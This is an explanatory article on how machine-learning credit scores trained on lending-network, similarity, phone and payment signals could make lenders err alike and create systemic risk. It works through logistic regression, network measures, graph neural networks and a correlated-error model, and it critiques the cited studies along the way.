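# Systemic herding risk when machine-learning credit scores are trained on lending-network signals

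## Credit scores, lending networks and herding: the basic ideas

A credit score is a number that ranks borrowers by how likely they are to default, or fail to repay. Banks, card companies and online lending platforms use scores to decide whether to approve applicants and what interest rate to charge. The usual inputs are facts about the borrower alone, such as income, debts and past repayments. Some newer models also use the borrower's connections, such as how many lenders already finance a firm or whether similar firms have defaulted. If many lenders train their models on the same connections, they may all lend to the same people and reject the same applicants, and a signal that misleads one lender will mislead the rest. Economists call this kind of crowding "herding". Financial regulators worry that it could lead to losses, or a withdrawal of credit, large enough to damage the wider economy.

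### From past loans to a score

A lender starts with a file of old loans. Each row holds the inputs the lender had when it made the loan and a label it could fill in only later, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted within a set period (usually a year) and 0 if not. *Network Based Scoring Models to Improve Credit Risk Management* (Giudici, Hadji-Misheva and Spelta, 2019) uses a typical file, with accounting ratios for 4,514 small and medium-sized Italian firms, 11% of which had defaulted.

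A statistical method then searches for the rule that best connects inputs to labels. Its output is an estimated probability of default, or PD. The standard method is logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the PD, the x's are the inputs, and fitting sets α and the β's to the values that make the recorded defaults most probable. Solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)). Suppose an invented model has α = −3, a weight of 0.8 on each missed payment in the past year and a weight of 1.5 on the debt-to-income ratio. An applicant with one missed payment and debts equal to 40% of income gets −3 + 0.8 + 0.6 = −1.6, which gives a PD of about 17%. Without the missed payment, the sum is −2.4 and the PD is about 8%.

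The lender turns the PD into a decision by setting a threshold. Suppose a loan of 100 earns 5 if the borrower repays and costs 45 if the borrower defaults. At a PD of p, the expected profit is 5(1 − p) − 45p, which is positive only when p is below 10%. A lender with that threshold approves the applicant at 8% and refuses the one at 17%. It will refuse some people who would have repaid and approve some who will default. The lender mostly doesn't see the mistaken refusals, because refused applicants never produce a repayment label.

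In a hand-built scorecard, an analyst picks perhaps a dozen inputs, divides each into bands and assigns points to each band. Anyone can read it, and each input counts separately. Machine learning automates much of this work. A decision tree, for instance, tests possible splits of the data and keeps those that best separate defaulters from other borrowers. It can therefore find that a second lender is a good sign for an old firm but a bad one for a new firm, without an analyst proposing it. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small trees, each correcting the errors that remain. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), some firms already use them to pre-screen applicants, score applications, price loans and set provisions, although the use of AI in credit risk as a whole was "still in its infancy".

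The newer methods are not always more accurate. Giudici and colleagues compared several by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly drawn defaulter a higher PD than a randomly drawn sound firm (random guessing scores 50%). Plain logistic regression reached 79.6%, a support vector machine 76.8% and a single decision tree 68.0%. For herding, though, accuracy matters less than how the rule is produced. Two analysts who build scorecards by hand will probably make different choices, whereas two algorithms trained on the same data to predict the same outcome can arrive at nearly the same rule, even if the two lenders have never spoken.

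### A small lending network

A lending network maps who has lent to whom. Borrowers and lenders are the nodes, and each loan relationship is a link. Some credit models instead use a similarity network, which links borrowers with similar records, whether or not they have dealt with each other. A network signal is any model input computed from a node's position in either kind of network. The simplest is the degree, the number of links a node has.

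An example lending network has three lenders, A, B and C, and five borrowers. A lends to borrowers 1, 2 and 3. B lends to 1, 2 and 4. C lends to 1 and 5. These loans form eight links. A fourth lender, D, then arrives and picks one borrower.

| Borrower | Current lenders | Degree | Chance that D picks this borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 3 | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 2 | A, B | 2 | 2/8 = 25% |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1/8 = 12.5% |
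| 4 | B | 1 | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| 5 | C | 1 | 1/8 = 12.5% |

The last column follows preferential attachment, a growth rule in which a node's chance of gaining the next link is proportional to the number of links it already has. If D picks borrower 1, that borrower's share of all links rises to 4/9, or 44%, and its lead over the others grows. The rule does not depend on whether borrower 1 repays. A new node with no links would have no chance of gaining one, so models of growing networks usually let new nodes start with a few links.

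Chen, Li and Li (2018), in *The evolving networks of debtor-creditor relationships with addition and deletion of nodes*, built a model of this sort for Renrendai, a Chinese platform on which individuals lend to one another. By the end of 2014 its network had 151,759 nodes and about 3.7 million links. Their model also removes links as borrowers repay, and it removes borrowers who have cleared every debt. This makes degree, the number of links a node has, an awkward measure of quality. A borrower with a degree of 1 may have been refused by four other lenders or may have just repaid four other loans.

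Chen and colleagues assume preferential attachment in that model, but the data support it only loosely. Under this rule, a few nodes collect a great many links, and the share of nodes with degree k falls roughly as k^−γ. They found a pattern of that shape, but γ settled between about 1.84 and 1.93 on Renrendai, while their model requires it to be above 3, a mismatch they acknowledge.

Better evidence comes from Italy, where banks can look up an applicant's total borrowing in a central credit register. In *Topology as information*, Pirogova, Mancini and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a bank-firm network for 2022 from the notes to company accounts. One sample held 113 large corporate groups with an average of 4.3 banks each, and the other held 175 companies with an average of 3.4. They estimated the probability of a loan for every possible firm-bank pair, leaving that bank out of the firm's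 degree, or number of lenders. Degree was the strongest firm-side predictor. The estimates imply that doubling the number of a firm's other lenders multiplies the odds of a loan by about 2.9 in the first sample and 3.4 in the second, while profitability and leverage added almost nothing.

Pirogova and colleagues conclude that banks treat a firm's existing lenders as a sign of its quality. That may well be right, but a one-year snapshot cannot establish it. Firms differ in how many banks they want, and Pirogova and colleagues also argue that Italian firms deliberately spread their debts so that no single bank has too much power over them. If a firm wants eight banks and gets them, each link will predict the other seven even if no bank consulted the register. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require data on the order in which the loans were made.

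### Why lenders agree

Suppose three lenders all refuse the same applicant, each with a threshold of 10%. There are three quite different ways this can happen.

Lenders that agree about an applicant's risk may be right. If the applicant's true probability of default is 20% and the lenders' models estimate it at 18%, 21% and 22%, this agreement is what good scoring should produce.

The three models may share a mistake. The applicant's true probability of default (PD) is 4%, but all three models learned from the same data that borrowers with a single lender tend to default, and this applicant has a single lender. Their estimates are 14%, 15% and 16%, even though none of the lenders looked at what the others were doing.

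Lenders may instead copy one another. The true PD is again 4%. Lender A makes an error of its own and refuses. B's model gives 5%, but B sees the refusal, supposes that A knows something, and refuses too. C sees two refusals and also refuses. A's error has led all three to refuse, and B's more accurate estimate has gone unused.

Herding here means that many lenders act more alike than the borrowers' true quality justifies, because they share mistakes or copy one another. Lenders who agree and are right are not herding. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on AI in American banks, does not make this distinction. It calls two banks "algorithmically coupled" if shared model designs, training data or vendors make their AI-driven decisions correlated, whether their models are good or bad. The distinction matters for outcomes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in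 a simulated financial market run by AI agents, correlated reasoning improved prices while the reasoning was accurate, but did harm once the agents shared misinformation.

Lenders copied one another before machine learning. *Understanding (Ir)rational Herding Online* (2023) measured this herding on Prosper, an American platform where many individuals fund each loan. Herding was stronger on larger loans and weaker where lenders had a better record of past success. These are only correlations, and a large loan needs more lenders, which leaves more room for imitation. Still, the weaker herding where lenders had better records is hard to reconcile with the idea that lenders were simply following the best-informed.

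Network signals make it hard to distinguish lenders making the same mistake from lenders copying each other. Lenders who all use degree can all misread it, as they could any shared input. But degree also counts other lenders' past decisions, so a model that rewards a high degree automatically imitates those decisions, and the staff who run it may not think of themselves as following anyone.

### Who bears the harm

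If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, all three will refuse 1 good applicant in 1,000 when their errors are independent, but 100 in 1,000 when their errors are identical. Both cases produce 300 wrongful refusals per 1,000 good applicants, but identical errors concentrate them on the same 100 people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses loan approvals as an example of this problem. Applicants appear to have several chances because there are several banks, but they have only one if the banks share a model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing a model makes refusal by every lender more likely.

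Lenders lose money mainly by approving people who then default. A single lender with a poor model can suffer large losses, which matter to its shareholders and supervisor, but other lenders can usually take over its good customers.

Systemic risk is the risk that losses, or a withdrawal of credit, spread widely enough to harm the financial system and the economy. The Bank of England describes how credit models could contribute to this. In its example, many firms rely on the same open-source components or data libraries, and an undetected error leads them all to misprice the same loans. Several important firms then take losses together and respond by lending less. The Bank compares this with 2008, when collective mispricing of risk helped to inflate a debt bubble. The European Systemic Risk Board (2025), the EU body that monitors such risks, classes the problem as common exposure, where one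 small shock hits everybody because they are all in the same position. It regards the risk as a new form of an old one, likening dependence on a few pre-trained AI models to dependence on a few credit-scoring models.

Careful management inside each firm does not remove this risk, because a lender's own expected loss is the same whether or not its rivals make the same errors. Correlation figures may not reveal it either. In a simulation of trading agents trained on overlapping data, *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) found that the correlation between their positions hardly changed from calm to stressed markets, while the risk of steep joint losses rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. These numbers do not carry over to lending, because loan books move far more slowly than trading positions, but they are a reason for caution about relying on correlation alone.

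### The chain in four links

The path from a model input to an economic loss has four links:

1. Network signal: lenders give their models the same facts about borrowers' positions in a network.
2. Shared decision: the models make the same errors, so the lenders approve, price and refuse the same people together.
3. Feedback loop: those decisions create and remove loans, and determine who ever gets a repayment label, so the next generation of models trains on data that the last one helped to shape.
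4. System-wide loss: the shared errors come due at many lenders at once, and credit shrinks.

The chain can break at any point. If degree tracks quality well, the lenders agree because they are right, and there is no shared error to cause losses later. The feedback loop is not strictly necessary, since a single round of bad loans based on the same signal could cause a loss. But the loop can make a small error grow over several rounds.

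Pirogova and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument. They warn of "Algorithmic Herding", in which models trained on network signals would automate preferential attachment and turn the credit market into an echo chamber. This is a forecast, and their data cover one year and include no machine-learning credit model or loan losses. No study appears to have tested all four links together.

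The closest to a partial test is a simulation by Li (2026), in *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*. Each market had 15 borrowers, played by small language models from three families. In every round a borrower could borrow more against collateral, sell collateral to repay, or do nothing. All the borrowers saw these options in the same order in 12 markets, while the orders were mixed in 12 matched markets. The order carried no information about which choice was wise, yet markets that listed borrowing first ended with 58% more debt than those that listed repayment first. Li then applied a hypothetical price shock to the final accounts, and write-offs came to about $630 per market where borrowing was listed first and $151 where repayment was. Write-offs rose faster than debt because a loan causes a write-off only once the debt exceeds the value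 of the collateral, and more borrowers reach that point when debt is generally higher.

So a signal that carries no information can still change how much debt a market holds and how much it could lose when many decision-makers share that signal. This is relevant to shared decisions and system-wide losses, but the evidence is limited. The borrowers shared the input, rather than the lenders, and the runs included no credit scores, network signals, retraining or loan failures. There were also only four markets for each leading option. Another result complicates any plan to rely on a variety of suppliers. Although the three model families had equal numbers of borrowers, one made 86% of the purchases on credit and another never traded.

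## How a borrower's network position enters a credit score

To build a network signal, an analyst first decides what counts as a link. The analyst can link borrowers to the lenders that finance them, to other borrowers with similar records, to the people they phone, or to the people and firms they pay. A program then reduces each borrower's position in the network to one or more numbers, which join income and debts as columns in the training file. The model is then fitted as it would be with any other input. This section covers what the network signal measures, how well it predicts default and whether lenders use it.

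### Lending networks and ordinary credit files

Credit files usually list a borrower's open accounts, past loans and recent applications for credit. Scorecards have long used counts of these, though few lenders would call them network data. The number of open accounts is roughly the borrower's degree in the lending network, meaning the number of lenders the borrower is linked to. It is only a rough match because someone with two cards from one bank counts twice. The number of recent applications is also a degree, in a network where a link means that a borrower applied to a lender, whether or not the lender approved the application. A bank with no interest in networks therefore probably still scores its applicants partly on degree.

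Researchers have tried more elaborate measures on peer-to-peer platforms, where individuals fund one another's loans. *Network centrality effects in peer to peer lending* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2022) applied three measures of centrality to a leading Chinese platform. Degree counts a node's links, betweenness measures how often the node lies on the shortest path between two others, and eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected nodes. Central borrowers got funded more often, paid lower interest rates and defaulted less. Central lenders invested larger sums and did so faster, which the paper attributes to their experience and better information.

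Lenders seem right to reward borrowers for being central in the network, though part of the association between centrality and repayment may come from how borrowers become central. Borrowers gain many links by being funded repeatedly, which is hard to do without repaying. A lower interest rate also makes a loan easier to repay.

Other ties have misled lenders. Freedman and Jin (2014), in *The Information Value of Online Social Networks*, studied social ties between members of a large peer-to-peer lending site. Borrowers with such ties were more likely to get funded and paid lower rates, but most of them were also more likely to pay late or default. Freedman and Jin conclude that lenders did not fully understand how social ties relate to a borrower's quality. *How friendship networks work in online P2P lending markets* also found that the number of a borrower's friendship ties was a significant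 factor in getting funded on PPDai, a Chinese platform.

This pattern makes herding costly because many lenders reward the same misleading signal. The lenders in these studies were people, however. A model trained on repayment records could learn that the ties predict worse repayment, whereas a model trained to reproduce past approvals would repeat the lenders' mistake.

### Similarity networks

Giudici and colleagues built a similarity network for their Italian firms by measuring the distance between each pair of firms' accounting ratios, after scaling each ratio by its standard deviation. They kept only the links needed to connect all the firms at the smallest total distance, a structure called a minimum spanning tree. They then used the tree to compute each firm's degree, its average distance to its neighbours, and its cluster. Defaulted firms tended to be grouped together at the tips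 of the branches. Adding the network measures improved three of the four scoring methods by amounts Giudici and colleagues call "not very large", and did not change the performance of the fourth, a decision tree.

Liu, Baals and colleagues (2024) went further in *Network centrality and credit risk* by using the neighbours' defaults. Their data came from Bondora, a European platform for personal loans. Removing loans still in progress, incomplete records and loans outside Estonia left 32,469 loans. From these they drew 10,000 that had not defaulted and 6,000 that had. A loan counted as defaulted once a payment was more than 60 days late.

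They began by computing Gower's distance between every pair of loans, which can handle numbers and categories together:

d = (1/P) × (sum of the differences on each of the P inputs)

For a numerical input, such as income, the difference between two loans is the gap between their values divided by the full range of that input. For a categorical input, such as type of education, it is 0 if the loans match and 1 if they don't. Suppose two loans differ by €1,000 in monthly income on a range of €5,000, by 24 months in duration on a range of 48, and in type of education. The three differences are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the distance is their average, 1.7/3, or about 0.57.

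The 16,000 loans form about 128 million pairs. The minimum spanning tree keeps 15,999 of them, which leaves each loan with about two neighbours on average. For every loan, Liu and colleagues counted the neighbours that had defaulted (deg₁) and those that had not (deg₀). They counted only neighbours in the training set, which held 70% of the loans, because a lender scoring a new applicant would not know how other pending loans will turn out. They added the two counts to a logistic regression alongside the usual inputs.

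The estimated weights were 0.165 on deg₁ and −0.136 on deg₀, so borrowers are more likely to default if they resemble past defaulters and less likely if they resemble past repayers. Judging by the standard errors, Liu and colleagues appear to have rescaled the inputs to a common spread. If so, 0.165 is the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in deg₁, not of one extra neighbour. Such a rise would lift the PD of a loan from 37.5%, the sample's average default rate, to about 41%.

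Both estimates are statistically clear, but the model as a whole hardly improved. Liu and colleagues measured fit with the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability that the model gives to the outcomes that occurred. A lower AIC is better. The AIC fell from 13,174 to 13,150 when the two network counts were added. Two ordinary inputs dropped out at the same time, so both versions have 18 parameters and the whole fall reflects better fit. On average across the 11,200 training loans, the model gave the true outcome about 0.1% more probability than before.

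The small gain seems to be real. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the counts at random among the loans, the procedure that selects inputs dropped them. The counts probably help by capturing ordinary resemblance between loans. Loans with similar records tend to end in similar ways, including some that a formula with one weight per input misses. Two neighbours in this tree may live at opposite ends of Estonia and never have met, and one's default does not affect the other's finances.

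*Leveraging network topology for credit risk assessment in P2P lending* (2024), a companion paper by the same team, reports a far larger gain using data from the same platform. The team added six centrality measures to three kinds of model. AUC rose from 72% to 84% for a penalised regression, from 76% to 88% for a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and from 75% to 86% for a neural network. These gains are hard to explain because the six measures do not use the neighbours' defaults and come entirely from loan records of the kind the baseline models already used. The paper also reports one of the measures, closeness, for only 15,221 of 24,000 loans, although every loan in a spanning tree can be reached from every other and should have a value. Until someone reproduces the result, the small gain in the first paper is the safer guide, especially as Giudici and colleagues also found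 modest gains.

Similarity signals also seem to matter more for typical borrowers than for unusual ones. Hegde and Bhowmik (2026), in *Network Centrality Feature Augmentation and SHAP Analysis of Inlier and Outlier Borrowers*, compared the two groups on the American platform Lending Club. Degree, distance to neighbours and cluster all ranked among the five most influential inputs for typical borrowers, but only one of them ranked highly for unusual ones. An unusual borrower's nearest neighbour may be dissimilar, so the neighbour's default is weak evidence about the borrower.

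### Phone contacts

Phone records show whom a borrower deals with. Westland, Phan and Tan (2018), in *Private Information, Credit Risk and Graph Structure in P2P Lending Networks*, obtained the call and text records of 784 borrowers from a lending company that operates in 20 countries. They linked phone numbers that had been in contact, which produced a network of 112,487 nodes. For each borrower, they computed the number of incoming and outgoing links, the number of triangles of mutual contacts and two measures of centrality.

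They set out to predict profit instead of default. Lacking the length of the loans and any record of what the company recovered after a default, they constructed a substitute:

profit = principal × interest rate if the borrower repaid, and 0 if the borrower defaulted

The phone network alone explained about 5.5% of the variation in the profit measure. Data on which businesses were near the borrower during calls explained 18.9%, and the terms and outcome of the loan explained 82.1%. The last figure is high mostly because the profit measure is calculated from the loan's principal, interest rate and default status.

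The 5.5% does not have that problem, but it is hard to interpret. A network measure could predict this kind of profit because it predicts repayment, or because it predicts which borrowers got large loans at high rates. The lender chose those terms, and the company that supplied the data already scored customers on smartphone and social media records, so the phone network may partly predict the company's own earlier judgement. The calls were also made after the loans began, so a lender could not have used these particular records to decide on an application.

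The statistical tests also overstate the evidence. The profit regression has about 74,000 rows and the default regression about 121,000, but there were only 784 loans. Each loan appears roughly 95 times in the profit regression and 155 times in the default regression, and the tests treat every row as independent evidence. If the rows for a borrower repeat the same network measures, the t-statistics in the default regression are too large by a factor of about √155, or 12. The t-statistic on outgoing links would fall from 22.8 to about 1.8, just below the usual threshold for significance.

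The results for outgoing links also appear to conflict. Each outgoing link lowers profit by about 9,550 in the profit regression and lowers the chance of default by 7.6 percentage points in the default regression. Westland and colleagues conclude that many outgoing links go with losses and defaults, but their default regression contradicts the claim about defaults. Taken literally, neither estimate is plausible. The average number of outgoing links is 293, so a reduction of 7.6 points per link would push the probability of default far below zero.

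The likely cause is that outgoing links and eigenvector centrality measure almost the same thing in this network. At the average values, the effect on profit is about −2.79 million for outgoing links and about +2.78 million for eigenvector centrality. In the default regression, the effects are −22.1 and +22.1. When two inputs are this closely correlated, a regression can give one a huge positive weight and the other a huge negative one, and neither sign means much by itself. The study shows that a company collected phone networks and lent money based on phone data, but it does not establish whether having many contacts is a good sign.

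### Payments

A bank can see a network among its customers from the payments it processes, without their phone records. In *Retail credit scoring using fine-grained payment data*, Tobback and Martens (2017) used 183 million payments over five months from about 2.6 million clients of a large European bank. Every client had a loan in good standing at the end of 2014, and the task was to predict who would default in 2015.

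They built two networks. The direct network links clients who have paid each other. The implied network links clients who have paid, or received money from, the same third party. Sharing a small landlord is more telling than sharing a tax office, so each third party gets a weight of tanh(1/d), where d is the number of clients who deal with it. With two clients the weight is 0.46, and with a million clients it is about 0.000001. A client's score then comes from a vote among its neighbours:

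PD = (total weight of links to defaulters + 2μ) / (total weight of all links + 2)

Here μ is the default rate among all clients, about 0.8%. In the direct network, the weight of a link is the number of months in which the two clients paid each other. Suppose a client has three neighbours, with weights of 2, 1 and 1, and one of the neighbours with a weight of 1 defaults. The client's score is (1 + 0.016)/(4 + 2), or about 17%. If no neighbour defaults, the score is about 0.3%. A client with no neighbours gets 0.8%, the overall default rate. In the last step, a linear model combines the network scores with the bank's own rating, which has 12 grades.

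The bank's rating ranked clients better than either network alone, but the two networks together outperformed it, and all three together did best. The direct network was most useful for the clients with the highest scores. Among the top 1%, it identified more than twice as many defaulters as the rating did, but among the top 5% it identified only 10% more. This fits the way the score works, since it can provide strong evidence about a client surrounded by defaulters but none about a client with no known neighbours.

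In the study, 52% of clients with a direct link to at least one defaulter defaulted themselves, compared with 0.77% of all clients. Defaults cluster among people who pay each other, perhaps partly because couples and business partners share money troubles. But the neighbours' defaults happened in 2015, the same year as the defaults to be predicted, so a bank scoring its clients in January 2015 would not have known about them. The 52% figure therefore does not show that a neighbour's past default gives a lender that much warning. A fair test would use only defaults that the bank had already recorded when it made the prediction.

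### Graph neural networks

In the methods so far, a researcher decides what to count. A graph neural network learns its own summary of a borrower's surroundings. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing it, such as its industry and sales. In each round, the network updates every node's list by combining it with the lists of its neighbours:

new list for v = φ(sum over v and its neighbours u of a × W × old list for u)

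W is a grid of weights learned in training, the coefficient a sets how much each neighbour counts, and φ is a simple function that lets the model fit relationships that aren't straight lines. After two rounds, a node's list also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. A final step turns the list into a PD.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultGNN*, applied this method to electronic tax invoices in South Korea. Their yearly networks contained between 420,000 and 985,000 firms, about 1% of which defaulted the following year. A link meant that one firm had sold to another. They built one network for risk from customers, who may not pay, and another for risk from suppliers, who may not deliver. They weighted each link by its share of the firm's trade. Without weights, a defaulted customer who buys 80% of a firm's output would count the same as one who buys 2%, but they found that defaults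 by large partners were much stronger warnings.

They compared the network model with simpler ones, including some that received counts of each firm's defaulted partners as ordinary inputs. They report a measure called the accuracy ratio, which converts directly to AUC. These are the results for 2021:

| Model | AUC, all firms | AUC, firms with no past default |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70.5% | 64.5% |
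| Logistic regression with counts of defaulted partners | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| Standard graph neural network | 77.0% | 70.9% |
| DefaultGNN | 79.2% | 73.6% |

The counts added almost nothing, while the network model added nearly nine percentage points. This does not prove that defaults spread from firm to firm, because the network model also uses the partners' industries, sales and purchases. A firm whose customers are all small builders may be risky even if none of them has defaulted.

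The improvement was smaller in consumer credit. Yang and Vasistha (2026), in *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction*, used 307,511 applications to the consumer lender Home Credit. They built a graph of about 31 million nodes and 50 million links, with a node for every applicant, past loan, credit bureau record and instalment. Their best graph neural network reached an AUC of 75.1%, compared with 76.9% for boosted trees trained on an ordinary table of the same data. Adding the network's summaries to the trees' inputs raised their AUC to 78.2%.

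In the data Yang and Vasistha use, each past loan belongs to a single applicant, and no chain of links connects one applicant to another. The model therefore uses only each applicant's own records, although Yang and Vasistha attribute the gain partly to shared credit histories. An applicant's degree here is the number of past loans and bureau records, the same kind of count that a scorecard uses. One of their designs loses this count because it averages the records of each type.

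Graph neural networks can work directly on lending networks. *Prediction of Bank Credit Ratings using Heterogeneous Topological Graph Neural Networks* (2025) infers a network of loans between banks and uses it to predict the banks' credit ratings, rather than those of the people and firms that apply to them for loans.

How much network data adds to a credit score depends on what other data the lender has. In *Network Representation Learning for Credit Scoring*, Muñoz Cancino (2023) studied the credit behaviour of a whole country, linking people and companies through family, ownership, employment and transactions. The network data helped most with companies that had little or no credit history, and its value declined as borrowers built up a repayment record. This is encouraging for new firms that struggle to get credit, but it also means that network signals carry the most weight where lenders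 have the least other evidence to catch an error.

### Which lenders use them

Lenders routinely use counts from credit files. Research on the newer signals more often tests possible uses than documents existing ones. The bank that Tobback and Martens studied had its own rating and supplied payment data for an experiment. Bondora scored borrowers on their credit history and personal and financial background, without using the network that Liu and colleagues built. However, the company that supplied the phone data sells scores based on phone and social media records to lenders in several Asian countries, and MYbank, a Chinese online lender, has a network score for its borrowers.

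Kim and colleagues came closest to a trial in a working credit business. Techfin Ratings, a licensed Korean rating agency, already scored firms with a logistic regression on financial and operational data. The researchers combined that score with DefaultGNN's and applied a risk cut-off to about 1.17 million companies. The share of companies that qualified for credit rose from 51.57% to 58.52%, while the default rate among them stayed at 0.41%. For sole proprietors, the share rose from 36.13% to 47.24% and the default rate fell from 0.14% to 0.11%.

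If those results hold, many sound firms that now fail the cut-off could borrow. But the exercise was retrospective, and no lender approved or refused anyone because of it. Kim and colleagues also describe the test data as unseen, but the data begin in 2018, and the model was trained on data from 2018 to 2020. If some of the test data come from those years, the model had already learned from the same economic conditions. A test on later years alone would be more convincing.

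### Who creates the links

A borrower's degree in a lending network depends on lenders' decisions. In the small network of the previous section, borrower 3 had one lender. If lender D approves a loan, borrower 3's degree rises from 1 to 2 that day, although the borrower's income and habits have not changed. A count of the borrower's recent applications rises even if D refuses.

In Liu and colleagues' regression on the Bondora data, a higher number of previous loans is associated with more default (a coefficient of 0.128). In Italy, Pirogova and colleagues found that firms with more lenders were much more likely to get a loan from another one. These results are compatible because the first concerns repayment and the second concerns lenders' choices. Together they suggest that a high degree can attract lenders without being a sign of a safe borrower.

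In a similarity network, D's approval adds no link, and Borrower 3's neighbours are still the borrowers whose records are most similar to Borrower 3's. The approval can matter indirectly, because the records may include the number of past loans, as they do at Bondora, and because only borrowers who got a loan can count as neighbours who defaulted or repaid. Phone and payment links mostly come from the borrower's own dealings, though a loan may change whom the borrower pays.

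Two lenders that misread a lending network are making a mistake about each other's decisions, whereas two that misread a similarity network are making the same mistake about the same borrowers' records. Each loan they approve based on a misread lending network also raises the borrower's degree, which the next lender will see.

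## How shared training signals make lenders decide alike

When two lenders wrongly refuse the same applicant, they may both have relied on a misleading number from the same credit register, or they may have made separate mistakes that happened to coincide. A simple model separates the two cases. Let a lender's score for an applicant be

score = q + c + e

Here q is the applicant's true quality, c is the shared error, which is the same at every lender, and e is the private error, which varies by lender. A higher score means a safer borrower, and each lender refuses applicants who score below its threshold. In logistic regression, for example, the score could be the log-odds of repayment, ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of default (PD).

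Assume that both kinds of error average zero, and that private errors are unrelated to one another and to the shared error. The covariance between two lenders' total errors is then

Cov(c + e₁, c + e₂) = Var(c)

because every other term is zero. If the lenders are equally accurate, each has a total error variance of Var(c) + Var(e). Dividing the covariance by that total gives the error correlation:

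ρ = Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(e))

If the shared error has a variance of 3 and each lender's private error has a variance of 1, the correlation between two lenders' errors, ρ, is 0.75. Because ρ rises when private error shrinks as well as when shared error grows, a lender that corrects typing errors in its own records becomes more accurate but also more like its rivals.

### What lenders can share

| Shared component | How the same mistake gets into several models |
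|---|---|
| Training data | Every model learns the same accidents of the sample. If the file has only three florists and all three defaulted, every model marks florists down. |
| Repayment labels | Lenders with separate customers take their default records from one credit bureau. If the bureau records a disputed phone bill as a default, every model learns from the false label. |
| Inputs | A credit register that leaves out online loans gives every lender the same wrong degree for a borrower. |
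| Vendor | Lenders that buy the same score get all of its errors, including those from data they have never seen. |
| Type of model | Models that fit only straight lines miss the same curves in the data, whoever trains them. |

How much a shared input adds to ρ depends on its weight in the models. If every model gives an input weight w, and the input has error variance v, it adds w²v to Var(c), so doubling the weight quadruples the amount added. Muñoz Cancino found network signals most useful for companies with little credit history. If models rely more on the signals for those companies, ρ could be highest for the borrowers lenders know least about.

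Whether lenders see the same network signal also depends on its source. A borrower's degree is the same at every bank that looks it up in a central register. In a similarity network, two lenders will find different neighbours for an applicant if each builds the network from its own customers, but the same neighbours if both build it from one bureau's file.

New shared inputs keep appearing. Sinnock (2026), in *BofA*, reported Bank of America's advice to add newly released metrics from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to models that predict late mortgage payments. The two companies buy and guarantee American home loans, so a flaw in their metrics could reach many models at once. Bank of America also said that modellers would still need other measures. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) supports that advice for ordinary credit scores. It models a mortgage market in which lenders see only the credit score.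 The main effect is a wider gap in wrongful refusals between disadvantaged groups and everyone else, which suggests that lenders' other information now offsets some of the noise in the score.

Lenders can make similar mistakes even with separate data. Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, tested this on census records from California. They gave each of two imaginary firms the records of 68,482 different people and had both predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Over 15 random splits of the data, random forests were more accurate than logistic regressions, but the two firms' regressions were more strongly correlated with each other. A simple model varies less with the sample it learns from. The result complicates the idea that newer methods make lenders alike, since logistic regression is the older method.

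Lenders may also revise their estimates together because they have all read the same news, and these revisions need not be mistaken. Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026), in *Headwind or tailwind?*, studied the probabilities of default (PDs) that banks assigned to private firms in four large euro-area economies. As public attention to AI rose after the release of ChatGPT, banks cut the PDs of firms in highly AI-exposed industries by about 5%. Banks also became less favourable towards market leaders relative to the leaders' competitors, and this change predicted later credit trouble even after accounting for banks' average PD. At least part of the joint revision therefore reflected q, the firms' true quality. Banks with expertise in an industry revised their PDs more, so banks were not all applying the same adjustment.

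### How often every lender refuses the same person

Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. To find how often all five refuse the same person, assume that the errors follow a normal distribution and that all good applicants have the same true quality. A 10% refusal rate then means that a lender refuses a good applicant whenever its total error is more than 1.28 standard deviations below zero.

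Now hold the shared error fixed at x standard deviations. Only private errors still vary, so the lenders decide independently, and each refuses with probability

Φ((−1.28 − √ρ × x) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The chance that all five refuse is this probability to the fifth power. With ρ = 0.5, it works out as follows:

| Shared error (x) | One lender refuses | All five refuse |
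|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 0.000005% |
| −1 | 20.8% | 0.04% |
| −2 | 57.4% | 6.3% |
| −3 | 88.3% | 54% |

The last step is to average over all values of x, giving each the weight φ(x), the height of the normal curve at that point:

P(all five refuse) = ∫ Φ((−1.28 − √ρ × x) / √(1 − ρ))⁵ φ(x) dx

Solving this numerically gives 0.6% for ρ = 0.5. The results for other values are:

| ρ | Chance that a second lender refuses, if one already has | Chance that all five refuse | Good applicants refused by all five, per 100,000 |
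|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.001% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.05% | 47 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.6% | about 600 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 2.8% | about 2,800 |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10,000 |

Each lender makes the same number of mistakes in every row, but raising the correlation from 0 to only 0.2 makes refusal by all five nearly 50 times as common. The more lenders have refused an applicant, the more likely the next one is to refuse too. With ρ = 0.5, a good applicant whom four lenders have refused has a 66% chance of refusal by the fifth.

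Greater accuracy can make this problem worse. If ρ starts at 0.5 and all five lenders then eliminate their private errors while keeping their thresholds, each lender's wrongful refusals fall from 10% to 3.5%. But the share of good applicants refused by all five rises from 0.6% to 3.5%, because the lenders now make identical decisions. When their private errors differed, a good applicant refused by one lender could still be approved by another.

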